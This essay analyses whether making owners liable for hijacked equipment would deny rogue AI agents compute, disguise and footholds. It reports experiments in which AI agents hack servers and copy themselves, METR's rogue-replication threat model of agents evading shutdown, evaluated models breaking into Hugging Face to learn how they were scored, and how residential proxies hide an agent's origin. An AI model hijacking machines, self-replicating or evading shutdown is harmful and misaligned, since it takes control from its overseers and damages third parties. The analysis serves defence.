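# Hardening incentives as a way to deny rogue AI agents access to hijacked machines

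## The proposal and the chain of effects it depends on

Hardening a machine means making it more difficult for an outsider to take over. The owner might install security updates, replace equipment that no longer receives them, change an unsafe setting, or disconnect a device that nobody needs online. These steps take money or effort, and when an owner skips them, the people harmed are often strangers whom an intruder attacks from the hijacked machine. One proposal for limiting AI catastrophes would make owners legally liable if an AI hijacked their equipment and did catastrophic harm with it. Owners who expected this would secure their equipment beforehand, leaving fewer machines for an AI to hijack.

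The proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the world's second most valuable blockchain. His November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" set out the position now known as defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Its supporters want to speed up technology, especially technology that helps people defend themselves rather than attack others. They also want that technology to spread power out, so that nobody's safety depends on a central authority staying benevolent.

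### What Buterin proposed

The idea of owner liability appears in Buterin's (2025) sequel, *d/acc: one year later*, which responds to the objection to d/acc that he had found most compelling. People working on AI safety had argued that good defenses might take half a century to build, while human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. Regulation would therefore also be needed to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin asked which regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short, and he offered two strategies: liability, and a way of pausing the world's AI hardware.

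Proposals for AI liability usually target users, the deployers who offer an AI as a service, or the developers who build it. Buterin considers users the best target in principle because they decide what the AI does. He accepts, though, that some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so someone with money, such as a deployer or developer, also needs a reason to take care. He then adds a group he thinks others have neglected, the "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", for example by hacking. They would be liable if the AI took over their equipment "in the process of executing some catastrophically harmful action". He expects the rule to create a very broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially in computing and biology.

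Buterin gives the idea about three sentences in a long essay, which leaves a legislator much to settle. He does not say where catastrophic harm begins, how courts would divide damages among thousands of owners whose machines the same AI had used, or whether an owner who had installed every update would still have to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the legal models a court might borrow. Negligence law imposes a duty of reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury, so a careful owner would owe nothing. Strict liability makes people pay however careful they were, and it already applies to unusual, highly dangerous activities and to commercial sellers of defective products.

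The rule for sellers is relevant because a router's maker, not the household that bought it, writes its security updates. Buterin's wording covers owners and operators but not makers, so a law that followed it closely would affect makers only indirectly, through customers who refused to buy equipment that might make them liable. Buterin similarly argues that if users are liable, developers will build products that assure users they won't face high liability risk.

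The forum proposal *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would instead make anyone who deploys an AI model answerable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Its rationale is that regulation works best when the single party most capable of preventing a harm bears full responsibility for it. The owner of a hijacked machine never chose to run the AI and may not know it is there. Still, the same rationale can support holding either party responsible, since the deployer is best placed to stop an agent from misbehaving and the owner is best placed to keep it off a particular machine. If the deployer is a criminal in hiding, the owner may also be the only one a court can find.

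Buterin says the rule is meant to make infrastructure more secure in general. In this passage, he does not infer that better security would also leave a hostile AI short of machines. He does, however, treat computing power as decisive when he discusses the hardware pause. Under that scheme, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three major international bodies. The bodies could withhold the signatures to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin argues that a cut of this size could easily determine whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins a fast fight against the humans trying to stop it.

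He describes both strategies as incomplete stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. If that is right, more and more ordinary machines would also become worth hijacking. He also warns against imposing liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from working without fear of lawsuits.

Six months later, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) explained more fully why Buterin favors this kind of defense. The essay responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one branch, kills everyone. Buterin wants defenders to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers, because a powerful AI could turn a central system of surveillance and control to its own ends. He also expects cybersecurity to favor the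 defender eventually, once developers can use AI to find bugs in their code before releasing it. He allows two exceptions that matter for hijacked machines. An attacker who alone had the best bug-finding AI would do well in the short term, and makers of products that are not critical for security would probably keep adding features instead of removing flaws.

### Two hijacked machines

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser and a command line, so it can carry out long computer tasks by itself. A compromised machine is one that someone controls without its owner's permission. A botnet is a network of many compromised machines under common control. What an agent gains from a compromised machine depends heavily on the kind of machine.

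A household might have an eight-year-old internet router whose maker has stopped issuing updates. An agent scanning the internet could find a known flaw in it and install a small program without the family noticing. The router has far too little memory to run a capable AI model, so the agent cannot use it to think faster or to store a copy of itself. But the agent can use the router's internet address. If it sends its traffic through the router, it looks like an ordinary home customer to a bank or cloud company. Residential proxy services sell this same disguise. With a hundred thousand such routers, the agent would have a botnet, which it could also use to flood a website with traffic until the site failed.

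A university department might have a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The server's job-scheduling page is open to the internet and still uses its default password. An agent that finds the page can install an AI model on the server and run it. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, it can install a copy of itself, as models have already done in controlled tests. This machine gives the agent compute, meaning processing power that can run AI models. The department pays for the electricity and may eventually notice that its own jobs have slowed down.

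To harden their equipment, the family would have to buy a new router, while the department would have to change a password and take a page off the public internet. Buterin's phrase "any equipment" covers both cases.

### Rogue and criminally directed agents

A rogue agent acts outside the control of its developer and its operator. A criminally directed agent follows the instructions of a criminal or a hostile state. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) draws a similar distinction in an advisory to companies. It reports that adversaries already instruct AI to break into systems, and warns that agents with ordinary assignments tend to do whatever the assignment seems to need. The firm expects that an agent will eventually go rogue and start hacking on its own.

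An incident in July 2026 came close to that description. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ISI Defense's *Security Advisory*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safety restrictions for the test. Hugging Face replaced all its credentials and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, though the models and datasets it offers to customers were unaffected. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents therefore wanted the machines for the information on them, a third use alongside disguise and compute.

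A rogue agent has reason to want its own compute because whoever runs the machines it started on can switch them off. It also has no legal identity, which makes it harder to open a bank account or sign a contract with a cloud company. Hijacking a server requires neither payment nor identification, but it is only one way to get compute. In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", in which, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and potentially multiply until they can do the work of millions of people. METR found no decisive barrier to this. The routes it identified included defrauding businesses by email to raise money and obtaining compute without legal standing.

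A criminally directed agent probably depends less on hijacked machines for compute, because the people behind it can open accounts, rent servers and show identification, whether their own or someone else's. They still have reasons to use hijacked machines: the machines are free, no provider can close the account, and investigators who trace an attack reach an innocent owner first. Owner liability is the same for both kinds of agent, because it depends on what happened to the equipment, regardless of who or what gave the orders.

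### Five links

For owner liability to reduce the harm an agent does by denying it machines, all of the following have to hold:

1. Liability changes what owners or makers spend on security.
2. The spending reduces the number of compromises.
3. Fewer compromises make some resource scarce for the agent.
4. The agent cannot cheaply replace that resource.
5. The scarcity limits the harm.

Owners will spend more on security only if they know about the rule, believe it could apply to them and have something useful to buy. Under Buterin's wording, they would be spending now to avoid a bill that arrives only after a catastrophe. An insurer could make the cost more immediate by charging careless owners a higher premium, and a manufacturer could respond by supporting its products for longer.

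More spending reduces compromises if it goes to the weaknesses that agents use. The department could buy expensive monitoring software and leave the default password in place. It could also change the password and still have the server hijacked through a flaw nobody knew about. That danger is greater if AI finds new flaws faster than owners can install fixes.

Whether fewer compromises leave the agent short of machines depends on how many it needs and how many it could take over. Suppose it wants ten thousand routers and could take over ten million. Hardening half of them still leaves five million, far more than it needs. Suitable GPU servers are much rarer than routers, so securing a few thousand could matter more.

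If a resource does become scarce, the agent can try another channel for getting the same thing, which is called substitution. It might rent home internet addresses from a proxy service, pay for cloud compute with stolen money, or log in with an employee's stolen password. Hardening can help defenders even then, because it may push the agent toward a cloud company that checks identities or notices strange activity.

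The effect on harm then depends on what the agent is trying to do. Stealing one company's files may take a single copy of a model and a few hours. A shortage of compute would hinder an agent much sooner if it wanted to run thousands of copies for months.

### How much less?

Each link can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so the useful question is how much less an agent would have. For any one resource, a simple calculation gives a first approximation:

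reduction = h × a × e × (1 − s)

Here h is the share of the resource that the agent would otherwise get from hijacked machines, and a is the share of those machines whose owners respond to liability. The variable e is the fraction of compromises that hardening prevents on those owners' machines, and s is the share of the loss that the agent makes up through other channels.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of owners respond and that hardening prevents 80 percent of compromises on their machines, so compromises fall by 40 percent overall. If hijacked machines would have supplied 30 percent of an agent's compute, the agent initially loses 12 percent. If it then replaces three quarters of that loss, it ends up 3 percent short. The shortfall could be larger for home addresses. If 90 percent of them would have come from hijacked devices and the agent could replace only a quarter of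 the loss, the same hardening would leave it 27 percent short.

The formula assumes that the agent uses every machine it can get. If the agent needs only a small part of a large pool, as in the example of the ten million routers, the true reduction is smaller and may be zero. The formula also stops at the fourth link, because harm does not necessarily fall in proportion to resources. An agent with 27 percent fewer addresses might do as much damage as before, or it might fail at a task that needed all the original addresses at once.

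Buterin wants his hardware pause to cut compute by 90 to 99 percent. He sets no such target for owner liability, and a much smaller loss of compute could still be worthwhile if it delayed an agent long enough for somebody to notice it.

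## Which hijacked machines can run or support an AI agent

How much of an agent's supply comes from hijacked machines, the h in the formula, differs from one resource to the next. An agent can take five things from a machine:

- compute to run its AI model
- a host for its control program, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the commands the model writes
- storage for files
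- a network address as a disguise
- a foothold in a network, meaning a position from which it can reach machines that the public internet cannot

An agent's control program and model can run on different machines. When a programmer uses a commercial coding agent, the control program often runs on the programmer's laptop while the model runs in a data center. A hijacked machine with little memory can also run the control program, as long as it can reach a model elsewhere.

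Storage probably matters less than it seems. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download the model again, so it only has to keep its notes, passwords and keys, which take up very little space. An agent that runs on stolen proprietary weights also has to keep at least one copy of the weights, because it can't simply download them again.

Even the weakest machine can be a valuable foothold. An office security camera may sit behind the same firewall as the payroll server, and an agent that controls the camera can try to connect to the server from inside.

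### Fitting a model into memory

While a model runs, the computer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training set, in its memory. The space they need is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts this to about 13.5 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The computer also needs a few gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

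Home routers typically have between 128 MB and 1 GB of memory, so even the compressed model would need more than 13 times the memory of a router with 1 GB. Most PCs in common use have 8 to 32 GB. The compressed model would fit comfortably in 32 GB, but in 16 GB it would leave only 2.5 GB for the operating system and other programs.

Speed is the other obstacle. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read nearly all of this model's parameters from memory. An ordinary PC reads roughly 50 to 80 GB a second, which limits the compressed model to four to six tokens a second. The 80 GB version of the A100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, reads about 2,000 GB a second, which raises the limit to nearly 150. If a job took 150,000 tokens of output, the A100 would need about 17 minutes and the PC roughly 7 to 11 hours, during which the PC's owner would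 have a noisy, slow computer.

The table below rates each kind of machine against a model of this size. The memory ranges are rough.

| Machine | Typical memory | Compute for a 27-billion-parameter model | Control program | Storage | Network address | Foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | 128 MB–1 GB | No | A small one | Very little | Home | Devices in the home |
| Camera | 64–512 MB | No | A small one at best | A memory card, if fitted | Home or office | Home or office network |
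| TV box | 1–4 GB | No | Yes | 8–64 GB | Home | Devices in the home |
| PC | 8–32 GB | Slow without a large graphics card | Yes | Hundreds of GB | Home or office | Local network and the user's accounts |
| Ordinary server | 16–512 GB | Slow | Yes | Hundreds of GB or more | Data center or company | Company systems and databases |
| GPU server | 24–192 GB on each GPU | Yes | Yes | Often many terabytes | Data center, company or university | Datasets, model files and cloud accounts |

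Hardening routers, cameras and TV boxes would therefore deny an agent addresses, footholds and places to put its control program, but would not reduce its useful compute. To reduce its compute directly, owners would have to secure GPU servers and, to a lesser extent, powerful PCs.

### A few GPUs serving many small machines

In an experiment at the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how well the two groups of machines work together. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they built an AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Five stood in for GPU servers, and the other 28 for ordinary servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras. The agent was designed to run its own copy of an open-weight model on the GPU servers, using one GPU with 80 GB of memory. On the other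 machines it installed only the control program, which sent its prompts to a machine with a GPU.

In 15 seven-day trials without human help, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. If one GPU machine failed or was overloaded, requests went to another, so defenders could not stop the agent by finding a central server.

The trial conditions favored the agent. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had software to detect an intruder. The small devices were also virtual machines, so the results are weak evidence that the control program would fit on a real camera. In the main trials, the agent did not have to supply its own compute because the researchers provided it from a shared pool of 30 laboratory GPUs.

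They tested the missing step separately by giving the agent administrator access to the five GPU machines. In 68.8 percent of 32 attempts, it got a model running and launched a copy of itself that used that model. Launching a copy that relied on a model elsewhere succeeded 93.8 percent of the time. Installing a model seems to be harder, though the researchers expect better preparation to close much of the gap.

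The shared pool also indicates how much compute such an agent needs. Each trial had two GPUs, which could handle about ten requests at a time. This was enough to run an agent on about twenty machines, although the agent took about five days to reach half the network. If an agent had only hijacked GPUs, securing a few servers could therefore disable many more small machines. But the small machines would work equally well with a rented GPU.

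David Lie, a Toronto professor who gave feedback on the manuscript, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*. He added that defenders can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses.

### Copying a whole model to a new server

To survive a shutdown, a rogue agent needs its model and control program on a machine that its operator does not control. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could achieve this by telling them to break into a server, copy a model and its control program there, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

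The researchers built four target websites, each with one planted flaw from a common class: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection or broken access control. The largest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ran on two H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The smaller ones ran on a single 80 GB A100. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run only on their companies' services and cannot copy their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the largest Qwen model instead.

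The results below are for the first target. The success rates leave out attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
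| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since a criminal can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Including them changes the results more for some models than for others. Opus 4.6 still succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts, but GPT-5.4 dropped to 12 of 82.

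Breaking in was often easier than getting a model working afterwards. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts but got a model working in only two. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 of 48 attempts and got a model working in 16, so 20 of its 32 failures came before it controlled the machine, even though the target was easy. This suggests that ordinary hardening would stop many attempts by a model of Qwen's ability, but fewer by one like Opus 4.6, which broke in on 35 of 36 attempts.

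The researchers also set up a chain of four cloud machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which attacked the third, and so on. The agent completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different class of flaw each time. This shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish that it is reliable. If each hop had the same one-in-three chance as an attempt on the first target, only about 4 percent of chains would get through three hops without a retry.

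Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test was far from the real internet. Their sites had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and they held login details that real web applications rarely expose. The instructions named the target, so the agent did not have to search for one. Few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and the researchers think finding a vulnerable one would probably be the main bottleneck. Liability would make that search longer if it led owners of GPU servers to secure them.

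### Moving the files

The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 GB on disk. Uploading it would take a little over 13 hours on a home connection at 20 megabits per second, or 16 minutes on a data-center link at 1 gigabit per second. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take an hour and a half to upload over the same home connection.

An agent can often avoid the slow upload by having the new machine download the model from Hugging Face, as it did in some of Palisade's attempts. A home connection with a download speed of 200 megabits per second would take about 80 minutes to download all 119 GB. Slow uploads are a serious obstacle only when the weights are not public, as with a stolen proprietary model.

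Outside experts were less alarmed than Palisade. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the agent's work as fairly standard intrusion tasks. He doubted that a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, could copy itself this way, because it would need too much hardware. He thought the more realistic worry for now was criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", but he thought the rapid improvement over 12 months was new.

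The experts also pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is strongest for offices, where people don't normally move files that large. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine on networks with GPU servers. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to notice an intruder. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model is also smaller than many video games, so downloading one probably wouldn't attract attention by itself, even in a home.

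### Model servers open to anyone

An agent can use the compute on some machines without breaking in. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some common ways of installing it expose it to the internet, and it does not require a password. Anyone who finds an exposed server can use its models at the owner's expense.

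SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, searched for these servers with the internet-scanning firm Censys. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. An agent could use far fewer than that at any one time. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, and a persistent core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. About 5,000 were highly capable and were online 87 percent of the time on average.

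Other counts support the lower figures. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for open servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026. They saw 152,137 internet addresses over the year but an average of only 13,254 a day, and half of the addresses were visible for five days or fewer. Some machines may also have been counted more than once because their addresses changed. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 21,100 on a single day. Xu's team checked only Ollama's standard port, which may partly explain their lower daily average.

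Many of these servers are weak. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often has 135 million parameters and takes up 271 MB, which is far too small to power a capable agent. In the SentinelLABS survey, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 percent of servers, and 72 percent of the compression formats observed were 4-bit. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 7 GB of memory, which many ordinary PCs have. Neither survey measured memory, so neither shows how many of the machines could run a 27-billion-parameter model.

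The owners are a mixed group. SentinelLABS placed 32 percent of the servers with the largest cloud companies and another 32 percent on telecom and home networks. Xu and colleagues found a heavier concentration in data centers, with ten hosting companies accounting for 47 percent of their observations. Those companies could warn a large share of careless owners directly. Few owners updated their servers on their own. Xu's team followed servers running versions with any of five known flaws, and for each flaw fewer than 3 percent of the addresses later showed a fixed version.

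Buterin's proposal has a gap for open model servers because it covers only equipment that an AI "takes over". An agent that only sends questions to an open Ollama server uses its compute without taking control of it, so a court might decide that the owner owes nothing. A law meant to deny agents compute would need to cover unauthorized use as well as hijacking.

### Hijacked GPU clusters

Criminals have already taken over much larger systems. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster, a group of machines acting together. Its developers intended it for closed, trusted networks, but many users connect it to the internet without a password. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a campaign to hijack such clusters in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). The campaign was active in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. Both work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against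 attacks of this kind.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Others had A100 GPUs. The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, leaving some capacity free so that owners would be slower to notice. They also used them to flood other sites with traffic and to find more clusters to attack. On one server, they could reach 240 GB of a company's source code, models and datasets. A single intrusion gave them computing power, an internet address to operate from and a foothold in the company's systems.

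A rogue agent could have used the same clusters to run models, but it would have had to compete for them with several criminal groups. These groups were shutting down one another's mining programs and blocking rivals from returning. Where miners have already claimed the exposed clusters, an agent would have to evict them or find clusters they missed.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed on the public internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first investigation. The number that have been hijacked is unknown. Some of the exposed servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the count does not show how many servers have GPUs.

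Owners have to block outside access to Ray or put a login in front of it, because its developers regard the behavior as a feature and have not issued a fix. Either step costs far less than replacing equipment and protects the kind of machine an agent would most want for compute. This is probably the best case for owner liability, since the owners are organizations that a court can find and that have money to lose.

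### How many GPUs would be enough

Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. Nobody has measured how many of them an agent could take over. Even if each of the 5,000 best Ollama servers had one such GPU, those GPUs would be only about one in every 3,000 to 4,000 shipped.

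In the Toronto trials, one GPU could handle roughly three to six requests at a time. That would probably be enough to steal one company's files, so hardening would have to be nearly perfect to prevent such a theft by making GPUs scarce. A million agents working at once, as in the more extreme accounts of rogue replication, would need roughly 170,000 to 330,000 GPUs. The Ray campaign's thousand-machine cluster would have to be duplicated well over a hundred times to supply that many, even if every machine in it had a GPU. Hardening could plausibly slow growth on that scale.

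### What smaller models would change

Models of a given ability keep getting smaller. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri examined more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed average score on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that some developers may tune their models for such tests, so practical ability may have improved more slowly.

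PCs would be the first machines to move up in the table. Newer model designs help because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. At 4 bits it needs 17.5 GB of memory, but the processor reads only about 1.5 GB per token, so a PC with 32 GB might produce as many as 30 tokens a second. The same model made working copies in 13 percent of Palisade's attempts, while its predecessor of the same size made none. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two models were tested only 31 and 25 times, but it happened without any increase in memory.

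If the tenfold annual reduction continued, a model with the ability of today's 27-billion-parameter one would need about 1.35 GB after a year, small enough for many TV boxes. After another year it would need 135 MB, small enough for many routers. Two years of progress at that rate is a lot to assume, because a very small model can store fewer facts. Guan and colleagues suspect that missing knowledge is the main weakness of smaller models in hacking, but their control program made up for much of it by looking up what the model needed.

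PCs are already sufficient for some crimes. Puri simulated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, all with models below 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of the campaigns could run on consumer hardware, and ten of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, introduced in 2017, would have covered even the highest estimates. No one has yet proven that models of this size would do every part of the work well. If they can, a criminal could run the whole campaign on legally bought equipment, and securing other people's GPU servers would not hinder the campaign.

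Smaller models would thus weaken the case for denying agents compute through hardening. Agents could use not only GPU servers, which mostly belong to organizations, but also PCs and eventually household devices, whose owners are far more numerous and harder to influence. As with the ten million routers, hardening half of these machines might then make no difference. The strongest models will probably keep needing large GPUs, though, so hardening GPU servers could still limit how many copies of a frontier-level agent can run on hijacked machines.

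## How residential proxy networks hide who is acting

A home router or TV box cannot run a capable AI model, but it has an internet address that websites tend to trust. The address ranges of data centers are public, and many sites routinely block them, as Rijo notes in *Explaining residential proxy* (2026). An AI agent working from a rented server may therefore look suspicious to a bank before it does anything wrong. A residential proxy service gets around this by sending the agent's traffic through a stranger's home connection. The industry calls the device that relays the traffic an exit node.

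### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent on a cloud server in Finland has stolen the password of a bank customer in Ohio and wants to log in without alarming the bank. It opens an account with a proxy company, and its request then travels like this:

1. The agent connects to the company's relay server and gives its username and password. The username also carries instructions, such as a country, a city or a particular internet provider.
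2. The relay server picks a matching exit node, in this case a TV box in Ohio. The box has already opened a connection to the relay server and is waiting for work. Because that connection started inside the home, the home router lets it through.
3. The relay server gives the box the bank's web address, and the box connects to the bank.
4. The agent and the bank agree on encryption keys with each other through this chain. From then on, the box forwards data that it cannot read.
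5. The bank's replies return along the same path.

In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) observed this relay in EarnApp, a program from Bright Data, which they describe as the world's largest residential proxy provider. Earlier studies found the same arrangement at several competitors. A customer can switch exit nodes with every request, which suits copying thousands of web pages, or keep one for up to about two hours, which suits a bank login.

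Hiding behind residential proxies is cheap. Ten providers advertised rates of $0.49 to $4.90 per gigabyte in August 2026, according to Rijo. If a login attempt takes 100 kilobytes, a gigabyte is enough for 10,000 attempts, so each one costs about a twentieth of a cent even at the highest rate.

Each party sees a different part of the exchange:

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The relay server and the target's replies | Whose home the traffic passes through |
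| Proxy company | The account, the payment, the address the customer connects from, the target, the time and the amount of data | The encrypted contents |
| Exit node | The relay server, the target and the amount of data | The customer's address and the encrypted contents |
| The home's internet provider | The home's connections to the relay server and the target, with their timing and size | The customer's address and the encrypted contents |
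| Target | The home's address and everything in the request | The relay server and the customer's address |

The security company Synthient collects the traffic that proxy software sends out at the exit node. It recorded about 9.2 million target domains and subdomains in one month for *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?*

Proxy companies may not keep records of everything they can see. Some evidently keep a good deal, since Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* advises them to search their existing logs for requests to certain domains. Records can also be lost, as when 911S5, a proxy service popular with criminals, shut down in 2022 and blamed a hacker for destroying all its customer and payment records, according to Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026).

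### Why blocking and tracing by address fail

People have other ways to hide an address, such as a commercial VPN or the anonymity network Tor. Sundvall and Brunsdon of the security company Infoblox point out that a website's operator can tell when a visitor uses one of these, but not who the visitor is. With a residential proxy, the operator mistakes the visitor for someone else.

A site that blocks an exit node's address also blocks the household that uses it. The block may soon be useless, because an address can belong to an ordinary home one hour and an active exit node the next, according to Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*. Attackers can also spread their requests across so many addresses that none stands out. In May 2026, someone used more than 1.4 million addresses to copy data from websites hosted by the security firm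 Qurium, as reported in Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026). With that many addresses, a customer could make 14 million requests with only ten from each home.

Residential proxies can also hide who is guessing passwords. In an attack on Microsoft that came to light in January 2024, the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard used residential proxies while trying common passwords on the company's accounts. The group got into an old test system and from there into corporate email, according to Clark, Guan and Liao (2026) in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*.

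Tracing an attack by its IP address leads investigators to the family in Ohio. If they examine the TV box while it is working, they may find the relay server's address, but not the customer's, which the box never had. To identify the customer, they need records from the proxy company, which may be in another country and may have sold the access through a reseller. It can also be hard to tell which company to ask, because several may offer the same home connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (2026) describes an investigation that tracked 26 million home IP addresses over 30 days and found nearly half of them at more than one provider.

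### What still identifies the customer

The customer has to open an account and pay. Alarum Technologies, the Israeli company that owns the proxy service NetNut, told Krebs on Security that NetNut checks its customers' identities. To pass a real identity check, a rogue agent would need someone else's documents or a criminal to register on its behalf. Other sellers have little reason to check. The people behind Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, sold access through a Discord chat server for $1,400 a month with unlimited traffic.

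If the proxy company keeps logs, investigators can use them to link an account to a target at a particular minute and to see where the customer connected from. If that was a VPN or another hijacked machine, they have to start again with a new set of records.

The customer's software sets up the encryption, and the way it does so can show the target what kind of program is connecting. This may expose a script that claims to be an ordinary browser. But attackers can disguise this evidence too. Synthient found that Kimwolf's attack code imitated how real browsers set up encryption.

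Timing can also reveal a proxy. When somebody visits a website directly, opening the connection and setting up encryption both involve messages to the same device, so the delays are similar. With a proxy, the website opens the connection with the TV box in Ohio but sets up encryption with the agent in Finland, which takes longer. Ali and colleagues showed that proxy companies could easily hide this difference by changing when they send data, which cut detection from 99 percent of proxied connections to 8 percent.

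Their alternative works because an exit node has to pass on whatever it receives. An internet provider can look for data that arrives from a relay server and leaves for a target in matching amounts at matching times. In tests on 15 months of EarnApp traffic, this method identified devices running the software with precision and recall above 98 percent, and it stayed fairly accurate despite attempts to disguise the pattern. The researchers simulated the household's own browsing, though, so results in real homes could be worse.

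A version for websites caught about 98 percent of proxied connections and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of direct ones. If a site had 10 million connections a day and 1 percent came through proxies, it would catch 98,000 of those and could wrongly flag nearly 20,000 direct connections. That is accurate enough for asking people to confirm a login, but blocking every flagged connection would annoy many real visitors. The method also shows only that a proxy is in use. To identify the proxy service's customer, an investigator would have to match traffic again at the relay server, comparing what comes in from customers with what goes out to homes.

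There are far fewer relay servers than exit nodes, so they are easier to watch. In *Exit Signs*, van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) reports reverse-engineering the exit software of 17 proxy providers and imitating it to find the relay servers it used, which turned up 3,900 relay addresses in eight months. An internet provider or university can compare this list with its own traffic records to find exit nodes on its network. The list needs constant updating, and five of the proxy providers reveal their relay servers only to software that logs in. The list probably covers only part of the industry, since Clark and colleagues cite a count of about 7,400 relay servers at one provider, IPIDEA.

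### Four ways to recruit a home

Some exit nodes are hacked devices. An intruder takes over a TV box, PC or old router and installs proxy software on it, often because a proxy company pays for each installation. Synthient saw Kimwolf's operators install a program called Byteconnect on hijacked devices, and soon afterwards saw it being used to try stolen passwords on email servers and popular websites. Byteconnect's maker, Plainproxies, did not respond to Synthient.

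Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports that about 20 percent of the exit nodes it observed in early 2026 were also contacting servers that Bitsight runs to catch signals from infected machines. Hackers may have recruited a smaller share than that, since an infected PC may also have a proxy program that its owner chose to install, or a larger share, since some infected exit nodes may never contact Bitsight's servers.

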